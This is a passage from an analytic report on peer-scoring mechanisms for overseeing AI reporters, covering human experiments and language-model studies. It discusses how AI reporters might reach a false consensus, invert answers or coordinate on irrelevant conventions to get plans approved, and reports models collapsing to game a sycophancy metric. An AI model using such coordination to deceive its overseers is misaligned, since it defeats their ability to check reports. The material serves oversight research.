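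## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters hand out the private signals, so unlike an overseer, they can count how many reports are honest. Economists have used this to test whether people playing for money reach the equilibrium that a mechanism's designer intended.

### Peer scoring against a flat fee

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), had 1,988 online workers play a game about children collecting sweets at Halloween. A group of children visits a house, which is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives M&M's with probability 0.2 at an A house and 0.7 at a B house, and gummy bears otherwise. A clown asks each child which sweet they received and pays them based on what all the children claim.

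Groups of three or four workers stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each earned $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round, which could be anything from $0.10 to $1.50. About 100 groups played under each of four peer-scoring rules:

| Reward | If all are honest | If all make the same claim | Groups honest at the end | Groups in an uninformative equilibrium at the end |
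|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one other player, with M&M's paying more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 5% at most | 46% always "M&M's" |
| Matching one other player, with both sweets paying the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | under 4% | 36% always "gummy bears" |
| Near-agreement with three others, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | none | under 5% split three to one, 11% random |
| Near-agreement with three others, unanimity an equilibrium | $0.50 | $0.15 | none | under 2% always "M&M's" |

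Under the first rule, only 8% of groups began in the "M&M's" equilibrium, so most of those that ended there reached it during the game. The second rule made the two constant claims equally profitable, which was meant to leave players unsure which to choose. Many chose gummy bears, and some said afterwards that they did so because gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of sweets).

The last two rules use Jurca and Faltings's idea of paying a player most when all but one of the player's colleagues agree with that player. They almost eliminated unanimous claims but did not make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players chose almost at random. Under the fourth, honesty paid more than unanimity, but three players who always said "M&M's" and one who always said "gummy bears" would have averaged $1.15. That split isn't an equilibrium, because the odd one out would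 gain 5 cents by joining the others. Players earned $0.57 on average, still more than if they had all been honest.

Another 411 workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. With peer scoring, between 15% and 20% of individual players were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules. Comparing the solo workers with whole groups instead would make peer scoring look worse than it was, because even if two-thirds of players were honest, independently of one another, only 20% of groups of four would be entirely honest.

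Gao and colleagues also used a statistical model to infer the four most typical strategies in each treatment. None of those inferred under peer scoring resembled inversion, although inversion was an equilibrium under the third rule. This gives some support to Kong and Schoenebeck's view that such equilibria are unnatural, at least for people who share an ordinary understanding of the words. Oddly, one of the typical strategies under the flat fee was close to inversion, perhaps because those players were paid the same whether or not their claims were true.

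### The dispute over the flat fee

Kong and colleagues object that the task took almost no effort, because players only had to repeat what they had seen. They also object that the experimenters told players the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would want to encourage honest answers.

The first objection limits what the experiment shows about flat fees. If examining a plan is hard work, a reporter on a flat fee has no financial reason to do it unless the overseer checks some reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer scoring may work better when honest reporting takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. But requiring effort would not make the uninformative equilibria less attractive. A player who always says "M&M's" doesn't need to look at the sweet, so if looking had taken effort, players would have had another reason to choose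 that strategy.

The second objection is stronger. The instructions told players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check, which discouraged them from treating honesty as the expected answer. In 2012, the behavioural researchers Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had found more encouraging results with a different peer-scoring scheme, Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum". They asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices, and the group under the scheme admitted to more of them than a control group did. The researchers also told respondents that truthful answers would be rewarded, which is the kind of encouragement Kong and colleagues have in mind. But the respondents did not play repeated rounds, in which they could have discovered a better-paid convention.

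Flat-fee players heard the same Halloween story as the other players, so the instructions alone cannot explain why they were so much more honest. But flat-fee players also had no partners and didn't see anyone else's claims, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of watching others. The experiment is better evidence that people can find uninformative equilibria without talking than that a flat fee is the best way to pay them.

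### Dominant strategies with and without bad equilibria

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Such a mechanism can still have bad Nash equilibria, as the second-price auction does.

Some strategy-proof mechanisms have no such equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat and each announces an ideal temperature. They set the heating to the midpoint, and each pays the square of the gap between that setting and the other's announcement. Ann's real ideal is 20 degrees, and her discomfort is the square of the gap between 20 and the setting. If Ben announces 24 and Ann honestly announces 20, the temperature is 22 and her total loss is 4 + 4 = 8. If she announces 18 instead, the temperature is 21 and her loss is 1 + 9 = 10. Whatever Ben announces, any lie makes Ann strictly worse off, and the same is true for Ben, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

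*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. People played their dominant strategy clearly more often in the second. This result supports Repullo's earlier theoretical argument that designers should not ignore the other equilibria of a dominant-strategy mechanism.

The players in the first mechanism may have misunderstood the rules rather than coordinated on a bad equilibrium. A mechanism of this kind has extra equilibria because some lies cost nothing, given what the others do, so someone who misunderstands the rules can lie repeatedly without losing money or learning anything. Either way, a designer has the same reason to prefer mechanisms in which every lie is costly.

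### How many steps people follow

Abreu and Matsushima's chain of small fines leaves only one equilibrium, but players must reason through many steps to find it. Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would. Sefton and Yavaş tested this with 90 students in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (1996).

Two players each choose red or blue. They earn 480 points each if both choose red, 240 each if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Without a mechanism, students chose red 22 times out of 24. Sefton and Yavaş tested a mechanism meant to get both players to choose blue. It split the game into 4, 8 or 12 smaller choices, which players submitted all at once, and fined whoever chose red earliest 90 points. With 8 or 12 choices, a player always gains by waiting a little longer than the other before switching to red, so the only equilibrium is blue throughout. With 4 choices, the fine is too small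 to rule out other equilibria, and there are many.

The results were almost the reverse of the prediction. Each student played 14 paid rounds, with a new partner every time. In the last seven rounds of the games with 8 or 12 choices, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue. In the final round of the game with 4 choices, 29 of the 30 students chose blue every time. In all three versions, students typically chose blue three or four times before switching to red, so their blue choices lasted to the end of the shortest game but not the longer ones.

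If the reporters in the earlier example with 1,000 rounds also stopped after four steps, they would report an unsafe plan honestly four times and call it safe the other 996 times. The overseer would approve the plan 99.6% of the time, although the verdict in the only equilibrium is the opposite 99% of the time.

Sefton and Yavaş ran a second experiment with another 90 students, in which the target was the higher-paying but riskier of two equilibria. The mechanism worked somewhat better there. Students chose the target throughout in 38% of sequences with 12 choices, but with 8 choices this behaviour had disappeared by the final round.

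More experience helps somewhat. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, used a similar game with 10 choices and 174 students. Half of the sessions used the original mechanism, and half used a version in which players choose in turn, which its inventors thought would be easier to understand. The original produced the predicted outcome in 15% of games and the sequential version in 10%, but by the last round these figures had risen to 30% and 18%. In the original version, students avoided the first mistake in the chain in 95% of sequences. That mistake is to choose the forbidden option first, which is wrong whatever the other player does. Students had more trouble acting on what this implied about their partners.

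Abreu and Matsushima had suggested explaining the mechanism to its users. Sefton and Yavaş did not include an explanation because students might have followed it just to please the experimenters. Sefton and Yavaş also point out that an explanation helps only if each player believes it has convinced the others.

### Fines that provoke retaliation

Other full-implementation mechanisms need far fewer steps but rely on someone objecting to a lie. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested one in which a seller can challenge a buyer. The seller first chooses how much effort to put into a product, and that effort determines whether the product is worth 120 or 260 to the buyer. Both know the value, but no court could verify it. The buyer announces a value, and a lower announcement means a lower price.

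If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the product for 5 more than the announced value. A buyer who has lied should accept this offer, because the product is worth more than this price. An honest buyer should refuse, and the seller then pays a fine too. If both care only about money, then in the only equilibrium the buyer is honest and nobody pays a fine.

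In practice, buyers who had received a product worth 260 understated its value slightly in 54% of cases. Announcing 240 saved them 15, and sellers challenged that announcement only 18% of the time. Most sellers correctly expected a challenge to fail. Buyers usually refused the offer after a justified challenge, even though accepting would have earned them money, because refusing hurt the seller far more than it hurt them. When the experimenters later let participants opt out of the mechanism, buyers did so 58% of the time.

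Fehr and colleagues tried several changes, which they describe in an online appendix. Lowering the price of the product by 20 gave buyers more to lose from a challenge, and small lies fell to 16%. But buyers still refused about 80% of justified challenges after high effort. In the first five rounds, each pair lost 7.9 points on average but could have gained 90 without the mechanism.

Lowering the fine to 80 made sellers much more willing to challenge, but it also led buyers to announce 100, the lowest value allowed, in 41% of cases where the product was worth 260. This guaranteed them a profit of at least 75, even if the seller challenged. An honest buyer would have earned 90 if the seller accepted the announcement, but lost 80 if the seller challenged it and the buyer refused the offer. Sellers rarely challenged honest buyers, but buyers' fear of a challenge was enough to make lying look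 safer.

These failures matter for any mechanism that relies on a dissenter or whistle-blower. The proofs assume that a justified objection benefits whoever makes it, but an objector who expects retaliation may keep quiet. Fehr and colleagues designed a new mechanism that makes sellers feel wronged in exactly the cases where they ought to object, so that resentment encourages them to do so. It achieved high rates of honesty, which shows that a mechanism can work better with real people despite a weaker theoretical guarantee. For some combinations of motives, they found that the original mechanism has only honest equilibria while the new one does not.

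Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, avoided this trade-off with a two-stage mechanism in which the parties report simultaneously. It fully implements any target when the parties know the state, and the guarantee still holds when they have small doubts about it. It also assumes less about how players reason, because it does not depend on what a player believes after a surprise. In their experiments, the mechanism worked well at getting people to report honestly, both with and without complete information. One plausible reason is that neither party has to respond to the other's announcement with an accusation. The failures of earlier designs therefore do not show that full implementation is impractical with people.

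### Groups that settle for less

People can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7. A student's pay in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing alone, so each of the seven numbers gives an equilibrium. Each student earns $1.30 in the best one, where everyone chooses 7, and $0.70 in the worst, where everyone chooses 1. But a student who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone in the group chooses 1.

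The lowest number in every group fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there, and by the tenth round most students were choosing 1. They had no conflict of interest and no reason to deceive anyone. Doubt that everyone else would choose a high number was enough to make a student choose a low one, and that doubt grows with the size of the group. If each of 15 others chooses 7 with probability 0.95, the chance that they all do is only 46%. When the same students played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

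Sefton and Yavaş's game with 4 choices led to a similar outcome. Choosing blue throughout paid each player 240. Choosing red throughout was also an equilibrium and paid 390 even after the fine, but the students settled on blue. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium, as several peer-scoring schemes do, therefore does not ensure that a group will reach it. The risk is greatest when a reporter's careful work is rewarded only if every colleague is careful too.

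### From people to AI reporters

The experiments show that people don't always play an honest equilibrium when one exists, or even an equilibrium that is the only one. The percentages generalize much less. In the Halloween game, 46% of groups ended up always saying "M&M's" under the first payment rule, but fewer than 2% did under the fourth, where the groups were also larger and played more rounds.

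The players had little at stake. If both students in Sefton and Yavaş's game with 8 choices switched to red after four, either could have earned 30 more points, worth 7.5 cents, by waiting one choice longer. Larger rewards might have made them think harder. The workers in the Halloween game also had no interest in what the clown concluded, whereas an AI reporter might want a particular plan approved. That would give it a reason, absent from these experiments, to prefer a false consensus.

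The players could not talk to each other either, and most had to learn about each other from earlier rounds. Copies of one AI model might make the same choice from the start, so we can't predict how long AI reporters would need to coordinate from how long people took. Communication could also favour honesty. Developers can train a model to be honest and tell it that its colleagues have had the same training, while the Halloween players heard only that any claim was acceptable.

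Better reasoning by AI reporters could help or harm the overseer. An AI reporter may be able to follow a chain of 1,000 steps, which would remove one reason why the small fines failed, if it expects the other reporters to follow the chain too. But it may also find profitable conventions that people miss. Fewer than 5% of Halloween groups found the three-to-one split that paid three of the players $1.50 each, and software could find it by searching the payoff table. The fact that people rarely reached a complicated false consensus is therefore weak evidence that AI reporters would avoid one.

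Whether AI reporters would retaliate is even harder to predict. A system that acted only to maximize its reward would accept the offer that the buyers in Fehr and colleagues' study refused, and the original challenge mechanism might then work as intended. A language model trained on human writing might instead imitate the buyers' resentment, or it might not object because it predicts resentment from another reporter.

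## Experiments that score language models against one another

The people in the laboratory experiments could change their reports once they saw which ones paid more. Most experiments that apply peer scoring to language models don't give the models this opportunity. Researchers collect the models' answers, calculate the scores and check whether honest or accurate answers scored higher. This shows whether a score can pick out good answers among those that models give today, but not which answers they would give after long training on the score, which depends on the equilibria.

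### Predicting one model's answer from another's

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen give language models three roles. For each pair of participants that have answered a question, one is the *source* and the other the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. If *A*ₛ and *A*ₜ are the two answers and *P*ⱼ is the expert's probability, the source earns

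log *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ | *A*ₛ) − log *P*ⱼ(*A*ₜ).

A source therefore earns more the more its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. The target earns nothing, but every participant takes a turn as both source and target. The expert earns the sum of the two logarithms, so it does best by stating the probabilities it believes.

In the running example, an expert that knows the participants are honest assigns probability 0.5 to the target saying "safe", and raises this to 0.68 once the source has said "safe". An honest source scores 0.31 when the target agrees with it and −0.45 when the target disagrees, for an average of 0.07. A source that lies while everyone else is honest averages −0.21.

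Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same correct probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected payoff. The proof allows other equilibria. If every participant always says "safe", the expert is certain of the target's answer with or without the source, so everyone earns 0. A participant that switched answers would still earn 0 if the expert ignored the change. If all participants invert their answers and the expert knows it, they earn the same 0.07 as honest participants.

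According to the theorem, honest reporting also gives experts their highest payoff, but the proof compares only the participants' payoffs. In the running example, an expert averages −1.32 if the participants are honest. If they always say "safe", it earns 0, the highest payoff possible. Experts trained on their own reward would therefore gain from the uninformative equilibrium, but the experts in the experiments were fixed models that received no reward.

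A second theorem drops the assumption of shared probabilities. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. In the running example, if the probabilities that different models assign to an answer differ by up to 10%, the theorem requires about 330 participants and 330 experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that no participant can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Both theorems apply only to participants that deceive alone.

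### What the scores detected

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and told one of them to give convincing false answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7B model to judge the answers directly.

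The pairs were chosen before the second round of training began, from a group in which three of the four participants were honest. The participants never adapted to one another's new answers. The result is good evidence that a weak expert can supply a useful training signal when most participants are honest, but it cannot show where a group would settle if all its members trained on the score.

The signal also depended on the expert. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest version of a participant outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. In a separate test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert, so wrong answers scored slightly higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the source, which widens the gap between a helpful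 source and a misleading one. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The most relevant test for false consensus varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Deceivers | Higher scores, Mistral-7B expert | Higher scores, SmolLM-360M expert | Effect of switching alone to deception, SmolLM-360M expert |
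|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest participants | Honest participants | Lower score |
| 2 of 4 | Deceivers | Honest participants | Lower score |
| 3 of 4 | Deceivers | Mixed results | Lower score |

The middle columns matter to an overseer that keeps or copies the highest scorers. With the Mistral expert, that overseer would begin to favour deceivers once they made up half the group. The last column is closer to the definition of equilibrium because it compares a participant's score with what it would have scored by changing its own answers. With the small expert, deceiving lowered a participant's aggregate score even when the other three were already deceiving, so on this evidence four such deceivers would not be in equilibrium.

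This is more encouraging than the theory, in which participants can invert their answers and earn as much as before. The theory assumes that the expert knows the participants' code, but the expert in the experiment saw only three earlier questions, with both participants' answers, before making its prediction. The small model may have kept interpreting answers literally, while the larger one may have learned the deceivers' habits from the examples. If so, honest answers kept their advantage with the small expert because it was slow to learn a new code, and that advantage could shrink over a longer series of examples.

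The deceivers were also following a prompt, which told each of them to lie convincingly but did not ask them to coordinate or maximise their scores. Convincing lies in answer to an open question may have little in common, whereas reporters that always say "safe" match every time. The test therefore leaves out the conventions that a reward for matching would encourage.

### Judges paid by determinants

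Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, have one model answer questions and three others judge whether each answer is correct. To pay the judges, they split the questions into two halves. For each pair of judges and each half, they count how often the pair gave each combination of verdicts. In the language of the running example, the *determinant* of these counts is

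(both "safe") × (both "unsafe") − (first "safe", second "unsafe") × (first "unsafe", second "safe").

For each colleague, the determinant from one half is multiplied by the determinant from the other, and a judge's reward is the sum of these products. Suppose the three reporters judge eight plans, four in each half. If two of them always say "safe", three of the four counts are zero, so the determinant is zero. If both are honest, the determinant averages 1.08 in each half, and the reward averages 1.08² = 1.17 per colleague.

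Other strategies fit the same formula. Let *d*ᵢ be the probability that reporter *i* says "safe" after seeing "safe", minus the probability that it says "safe" after seeing "unsafe". Honesty gives *d*ᵢ = 1, ignoring the signal gives 0 and inversion gives −1. Reporter *i* then earns on average

1.17 × *d*ᵢ² × *d*ⱼ²

from each colleague *j*. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, but the proof makes an exception for relabelled reports. The squares show why. A reporter that inverts changes the sign of both determinants, and their product stays the same. Under the original matching reward, a lone inverter among honest colleagues would have lost more than half its pay. Here it loses nothing, so every mixture of honest and inverting reporters is an equilibrium:

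| Reporters that invert | Reward of each reporter | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 89.6% |
| One | 2.33 | 70.4% |
| Two | 2.33 | 29.6% |
| All three | 2.33 | 10.4% |

The paper's main theorem is about judges that learn by repeatedly adjusting their probabilities in whichever direction raises their expected reward, in steps that shrink over time. Chen and colleagues conclude that these judges converge to the unique Nash equilibrium, which is honest. It is unique only because their set-up excludes the other equilibria by keeping each judge's policy close to a truthful reference policy. They also assume that a judge's expected reward is concave near that policy, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as the judge becomes more honest. This assumption fails in the running example, where the reward grows with the square of *d*ᵢ and so rises faster and faster.

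Under this formula, a reporter raises its reward by moving *d*ᵢ away from zero in either direction. If at least one colleague's reports are informative, a reporter that starts with a positive *d*ᵢ becomes honest, and one that starts with a negative *d*ᵢ becomes inverted, even if its colleagues are honest. A reporter that starts at exactly zero stays there. Reporters therefore become honest from far more starting points than under the matching reward, where a modest share of colleagues saying "safe" could lead an honest reporter to stop being honest.

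The determinant also raises the reward for coordinating on something irrelevant. If the reporters all base their reports on the number of letters in a plan's title, each receives 9 per colleague, almost eight times the reward for honest reporting. The theorems rule this out by assuming that judges' verdicts are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the models run separately, but models that run separately may still have learned the same mistakes.

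In their experiments, the judges were three models with about 7 billion parameters each, and ten rounds of adjustment produced clear gains. The table gives accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Best of the earlier methods, majority vote | Strongest judge alone, before adjustment | Majority vote after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
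| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the two weaker judges, which each gained more than 20 percentage points on MMLU. On GPQA, even the adjusted majority scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In one example that Chen and colleagues print, all three judges wrongly rejected a correct answer before adjustment and accepted it afterwards. In another, all three wrongly accepted "a mouse runs from a coyote" as an example of learned behaviour, and two still accepted it after adjustment.

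All these runs began with the models' ordinary judgements, which were usually better than chance. The formula predicts improvement from such a start, so the accuracy gains are consistent with it. The experiments included no judges that began with a shared bias or a reversed code, so the gains are little evidence of how such judges would perform.

### Language models as survey respondents

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which the survey of psychologists used, each respondent gives an answer and forecasts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents forecast. If 60% say "unsafe" after forecasting that 40% would, each "unsafe" answer scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A second score rewards accurate forecasts.

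Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, used the method to combine the verdicts of four language models on 871 code-review items. Every version was less accurate than a plain majority vote, by about one percentage point. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern. But the method improved *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, reducing average calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu also withdrew a claim that the combined models outperform the best single model, until it can be tested on a harder benchmark.

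Liu's explanation is that the method's assumptions don't fit language models. The models share much of their training data, so their errors are not independent. They are also not strategic agents, and the confidence they state is a sample of text rather than a coherent belief. The objection about independence applies to every scheme in this section, while the one about strategy depends on how an overseer uses the score. Liu's models had nothing to gain from a high score, so the experiment couldn't test incentives. If a developer trains a model on the score, training favours whatever behaviour scores well, even if the model never reasons about its reward.

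### Web pages that coordinate

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) scores web pages that compete for a place in an AI-written summary. To score a page, its system, Truthful Text Summarization, uses a language model to list claims from the other pages, so the page cannot choose the claims used to judge it. The model then records whether the page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The system calculates the score with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement across different claims, and leaves pages that score below a threshold out of the final summary.

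Let π be the share of claims that are true. Let η be the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one, and let η̄ be the average of η over the other pages. If every page takes a position on every claim, the expected score is

2π(1 − π) × η × η̄.

If the pages are honest and as accurate as the three reporters, and half the claims are true, this gives 0.18, the same score those reporters received. The guarantee that honesty scores best assumes that η̄ is positive, meaning that the other pages are informative on average. If most of them inverted the truth, η̄ would be negative and a page would score best by inverting it too.

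The finite-sample guarantee also requires far more claims than a summary of a few web pages will contain. For pages of this accuracy, it takes about 6,700 claims to ensure that misreporting a quarter of them could gain a page no more than a tenth of the value of being included.

The measured results are much better than this bound implies. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the pages for each question. Most were reliable, but one was deceptive and one contained hidden instructions to the summariser. The summaries gave the right answer 72% of the time on one set of questions and 77% on another, compared with 39% and 38% for the best alternative. As the researchers reversed more of the positions in one reliable page, that page's score fell steadily.

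One experiment tested coordination by adding four pages that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement rewarded these pages and ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. Truthful Text Summarization gave the four pages scores near zero and still ranked the reliable pages highest. This follows from the formula, because a page that gives the same response to every claim has η = 0.

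A group that told one consistent false story would be harder to handle. Suppose there are four honest pages and four that all support the same half of the claims, chosen without regard to the truth. Like the reporters that went by titles, each coordinated page gets 0.5 from each partner, so it scores (3 × 0.5)/7 = 0.21. The honest pages score (3 × 0.18)/7 = 0.08. Both groups pass Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.06, and the false story ranks first. Their theorems assume that no page copies another, and they recommend removing near-duplicates first, but a group could rewrite the same story in different words.

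Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If ten pages assert one thing and a single page asserts the opposite, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to believe the single page. They suggest adding outside information, such as each publisher's reputation.

### Training on a peer score

None of the four projects tests whether models that train together on such scores drift to an uninformative or inverted equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the questions of how sources would adapt over time and whether honest equilibria would be stable. Two later studies come closer to such a test, but both train a single model on the agreement among its own answers.

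Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to make models less likely to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. They sampled 64 answers to each true-or-false question from one model, scored them as if each came from a different respondent, and trained the model to give high-scoring answers. For their main test model, SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The effect on the same questions was weaker for Phi-3 and close to zero for most of the other three models.

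Like similar theories, theirs does not rule out inversion. In a large group, no shared rule for answering earns a higher information score than honesty, but reversing every answer earns the same score. They expect ordinary models to avoid this inversion because the models start out close to honest and would have to pass through less informative answers, which score lower, to reach it. They report no run that ended in inversion.

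Two of the runs by Mytsyk and colleagues collapsed onto a constant answer. If all 64 answers and forecasts agree, every answer scores zero, so training leaves the model unchanged. Training can also push the model toward this state. Suppose 90% of the answers are "true" while every forecast is still 70%. A "true" then scores log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 and a "false" scores −1.10, so training makes "true" even more common. The reward for accurate forecasts is supposed to close the gap between the forecasts and the actual share of "true" answers. One collapse happened when Mytsyk and colleagues removed that reward, but the other, with Phi-3, happened under the full score.

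The collapsed models had zero measured sycophancy, a perfect score on the measure that guided training, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it under pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues discovered the problem because accuracy had dropped to about 50%. For Phi-3, they then used the correct answers to choose an earlier version of the model by hand. An overseer without correct answers could still have noticed that the model's answers never varied, but that check would not reveal inversion or a convention based on an irrelevant feature.

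Mytsyk and colleagues also compared several peer-scoring schemes, and the strength of a scheme's equilibrium guarantee didn't predict how well it reduced sycophancy. A variant called Robust BTS makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more, yet neither of its two versions reduced sycophancy significantly. Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee but gives larger rewards for rarer answers, and it worked about as well as the original BTS. The researchers suspect that these larger rewards explain why it outperformed Robust BTS. However, they ran each scheme only once, and they could not explain why a reward based on forecasts alone worked nearly as well as the full score.

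*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies the simpler case of a reward for agreement or for matching the majority. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 64 ten-option questions by naming a letter, and was trained with a reward based on how its sampled answers compared with one another. Without enough of a bonus for exploring different answers, it collapsed, mostly onto the same letter for every question. The study predicts how large the bonus must be to prevent this. With the majority reward and groups of 8 to 64 samples, every run with 80% of the predicted bonus collapsed, and no run with about 120% did. One would expect this drift to a constant answer from the theory of matching rewards, and it happened without any plan to collude.

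In both studies the "reporters" are samples from one model, so each training step changes all of them together. Separately trained models could diverge, since the determinant score permits some to reverse their answers while others report honestly. They could also develop conventions that samples from a single model would not reveal. A direct test would train several separate models on one another's reports, start some groups from honest answers and others from constant or reversed ones, and measure accuracy on questions whose answers are not used to compute the reward.

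## How language models come to agree on wrong answers

Language models often agree on wrong answers, even on standard benchmarks, where each model can't see the others' answers and isn't rewarded for matching them. When models make the same mistakes under these conditions, the cause can't be an equilibrium or a pact.

### Errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more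 errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably share mistakes on them too. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong answers always match. In the three-reporter example, the relevant measure is how often the reporters are wrong about the same plan.

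Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers this case. For yes-or-no answers it reduces to

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two of the original reporters have *c*ₒ = *c*ₑ = 0.68, so κ is 0. If they always received the same signal, κ would be 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

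The pattern also appears in recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *r* provide as much statistical information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

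Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose 3% of the keys were wrong, and three judges were actually right 95% of the time with independent errors. They would all be marked wrong on the miskeyed questions, so they would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested a group of much less accurate judges, whose real errors would far outnumber the false ones.

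*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines the six unanimous answers that were marked wrong when a panel of models answered 198 science questions. Four were genuine errors, and each came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole when the question called for something else.

### What shared errors do to a majority

If three reporters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they share all their errors. Real models fall in between. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items including factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. They treat each judgement as a score with a part common to all the models and a part specific to one, and estimate ρ, the share of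 the variation that comes from the common part. For repeated answers from a single model, ρ was typically close to 1, so a majority of three answers was hardly more accurate than one answer. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

Applying their formula to reporters that are each right 80% of the time gives these results:

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.6 | Identical errors |
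|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 83.0% | 80% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 6.4% | 20% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 98.5% | 90.9% | 80% |
| Majority of a very large group is right | almost 100% | 86.1% | 80% |

At ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of correlated reporters is less reliable than three independent ones. Yet an overseer that judged reporters by agreement would rate the correlated ones higher, because two honest reporters would match 80% of the time instead of 68%.

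Results from a real panel were close to the middle column. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and their majority 82.9%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 91% of the time.

Large groups of models can fail together more often than correlations between pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%.

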